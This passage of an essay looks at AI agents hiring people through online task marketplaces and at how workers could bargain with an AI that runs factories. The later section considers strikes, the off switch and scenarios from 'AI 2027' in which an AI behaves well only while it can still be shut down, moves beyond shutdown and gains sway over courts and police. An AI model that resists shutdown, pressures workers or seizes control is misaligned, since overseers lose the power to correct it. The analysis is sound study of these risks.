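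In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) counted 303 job listings available on 20 February, with a median price of $25 per worker. Some listings were for hundreds of people, mostly for social media campaigns, so the total number of places was 12,049. People had sent in 50,953 applications, but the figures suggest that they had filled only about 295 places, or roughly one for every 170 applications. The site marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those showed no places filled.

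Three months later, slightly more work was on offer. For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981 listings on 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Customers had already cancelled 531 of them. After excluding advertisements and other posts that offered no task, YeckehZaare was left with 779 listings, fewer than half of which required any action in the physical world. Two sites competing with RentAHuman were nearly empty.

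A journalist from WIRED offered his services to AI agents for $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that no AI approached him, so he began applying for jobs. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of a start-up. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him.

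Most of the tasks seem to come from people. heise online's *Rent a human* notes that humans write some of them and that a few are nonsense. Of the 779 tasks that YeckehZaare examined, the sites attributed 676 to humans and 72 to agents or bots, which used 20 different names. Nobody has verified these labels. Mehta and Deshkumar found that about a third of the February listings had arrived through software rather than the website, yet the site labelled all of those customers as human too. People can also use such software, so the number of tasks that an AI decided to post is unknown.

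Even when an AI agent does the hiring, it usually works for a company or a developer, as JURIST points out. Adi, for example, was promoting a start-up. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that a couple of agents, including a coding assistant that advertised parts of its own work, may have acted without a person's approval, but could not rule out a human operator. There is no good evidence so far that an AI has used the site for its own purposes.

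The marketplace shows that an AI offering small sums for simple errands would easily find applicants, and that many of them would not know whether their employer was a person. It provides no evidence about the people an AI would find hardest to replace, such as engineers who service lithography machines. They already have well-paid jobs and would not be interested in earning $25.

### Strikes, refusal and the off switch

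The power of a strike depends largely on how long the employer would need to replace the strikers. Suppose an AI runs a chip factory that loses $5 million for every day it stands idle, and the technicians demand a pay rise costing $100,000 a day. The AI expects to have robots that can replace them in 1,000 days, so agreeing would cost it $100 million.

| Time needed to train replacements | Cost of a strike | What the AI would do |
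|---|---|---|
| 200 days | $1 billion | Agree to the rise |
| 20 days | $100 million | Gain nothing either way |
| 2 days | $10 million | Let them strike |

A factory ranks lower in this table when an AI directs its human workers. If an AI can talk a newcomer through the work, the technicians lose most of their power long before any robot arrives. A strike would work better before they let an AI record how they work.

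Workers bargaining with an AI would also have to demand limits on automation, because higher pay alone would not stop it from replacing them. In October 2024 some 45,000 dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days. They won a pay rise of 62% over six years, and their new contract kept a ban on fully automated terminals. An AI that planned to get rid of its workers could easily agree to such a pay rise, but it would have to give up its plan to agree to the ban. The dockworkers' example is encouraging, but their employers had to obey the law, and a contract with an AI that controlled the courts would protect workers much less.

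Individual workers achieve very little by refusing a job that others want. In *AI 2027*, machines have already put many people out of work before the zones open, so the AI can choose among millions of applicants. Many of the remaining jobs may also be what Restrepo calls supplementary work, which includes hospitality and customer support, according to Fortune's summary (2026). A strike by waiters, for example, would not shut down the power stations.

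Switching the AI off is a more serious threat than a strike. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 behaves well in December 2027 because people could probably still shut it down. But the threat weakens as people come to rely on the AI. Officials in *AI 2027* would feel lost without their adviser, and in the Sable story, turning off the computers would also stop everyone's medical treatment. Karnofsky adds that a large population of AIs would probably find somewhere to operate that people could not shut down.

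Competition between countries weakens all these kinds of pressure. In *AI 2027*, China offers major concessions in return for a pause, but the American president refuses because his side is winning. Countries around the world later accept robot factories because early investors have become trillionaires. If nine out of ten governments refused the factories, the tenth could have all of them, along with the tax revenue and weapons.

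Some countries and workers keep their power despite competition. No other country can replace the Netherlands as the home of ASML, and Taiwan would be nearly as hard to replace. The Dutch government could slow chip production everywhere by stopping ASML from servicing its machines. ASML's engineers could also organise far more easily than 787,000 strangers on a website, but they would need protection from bribes and threats before an AI gained any influence over the police.

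Rival AIs could help workers by bidding for their labour, as Russian landowners once competed for peasants, at least until each AI had enough robots. In *AI 2027*, the AIs merge rather than compete, so workers cannot play one off against the other.
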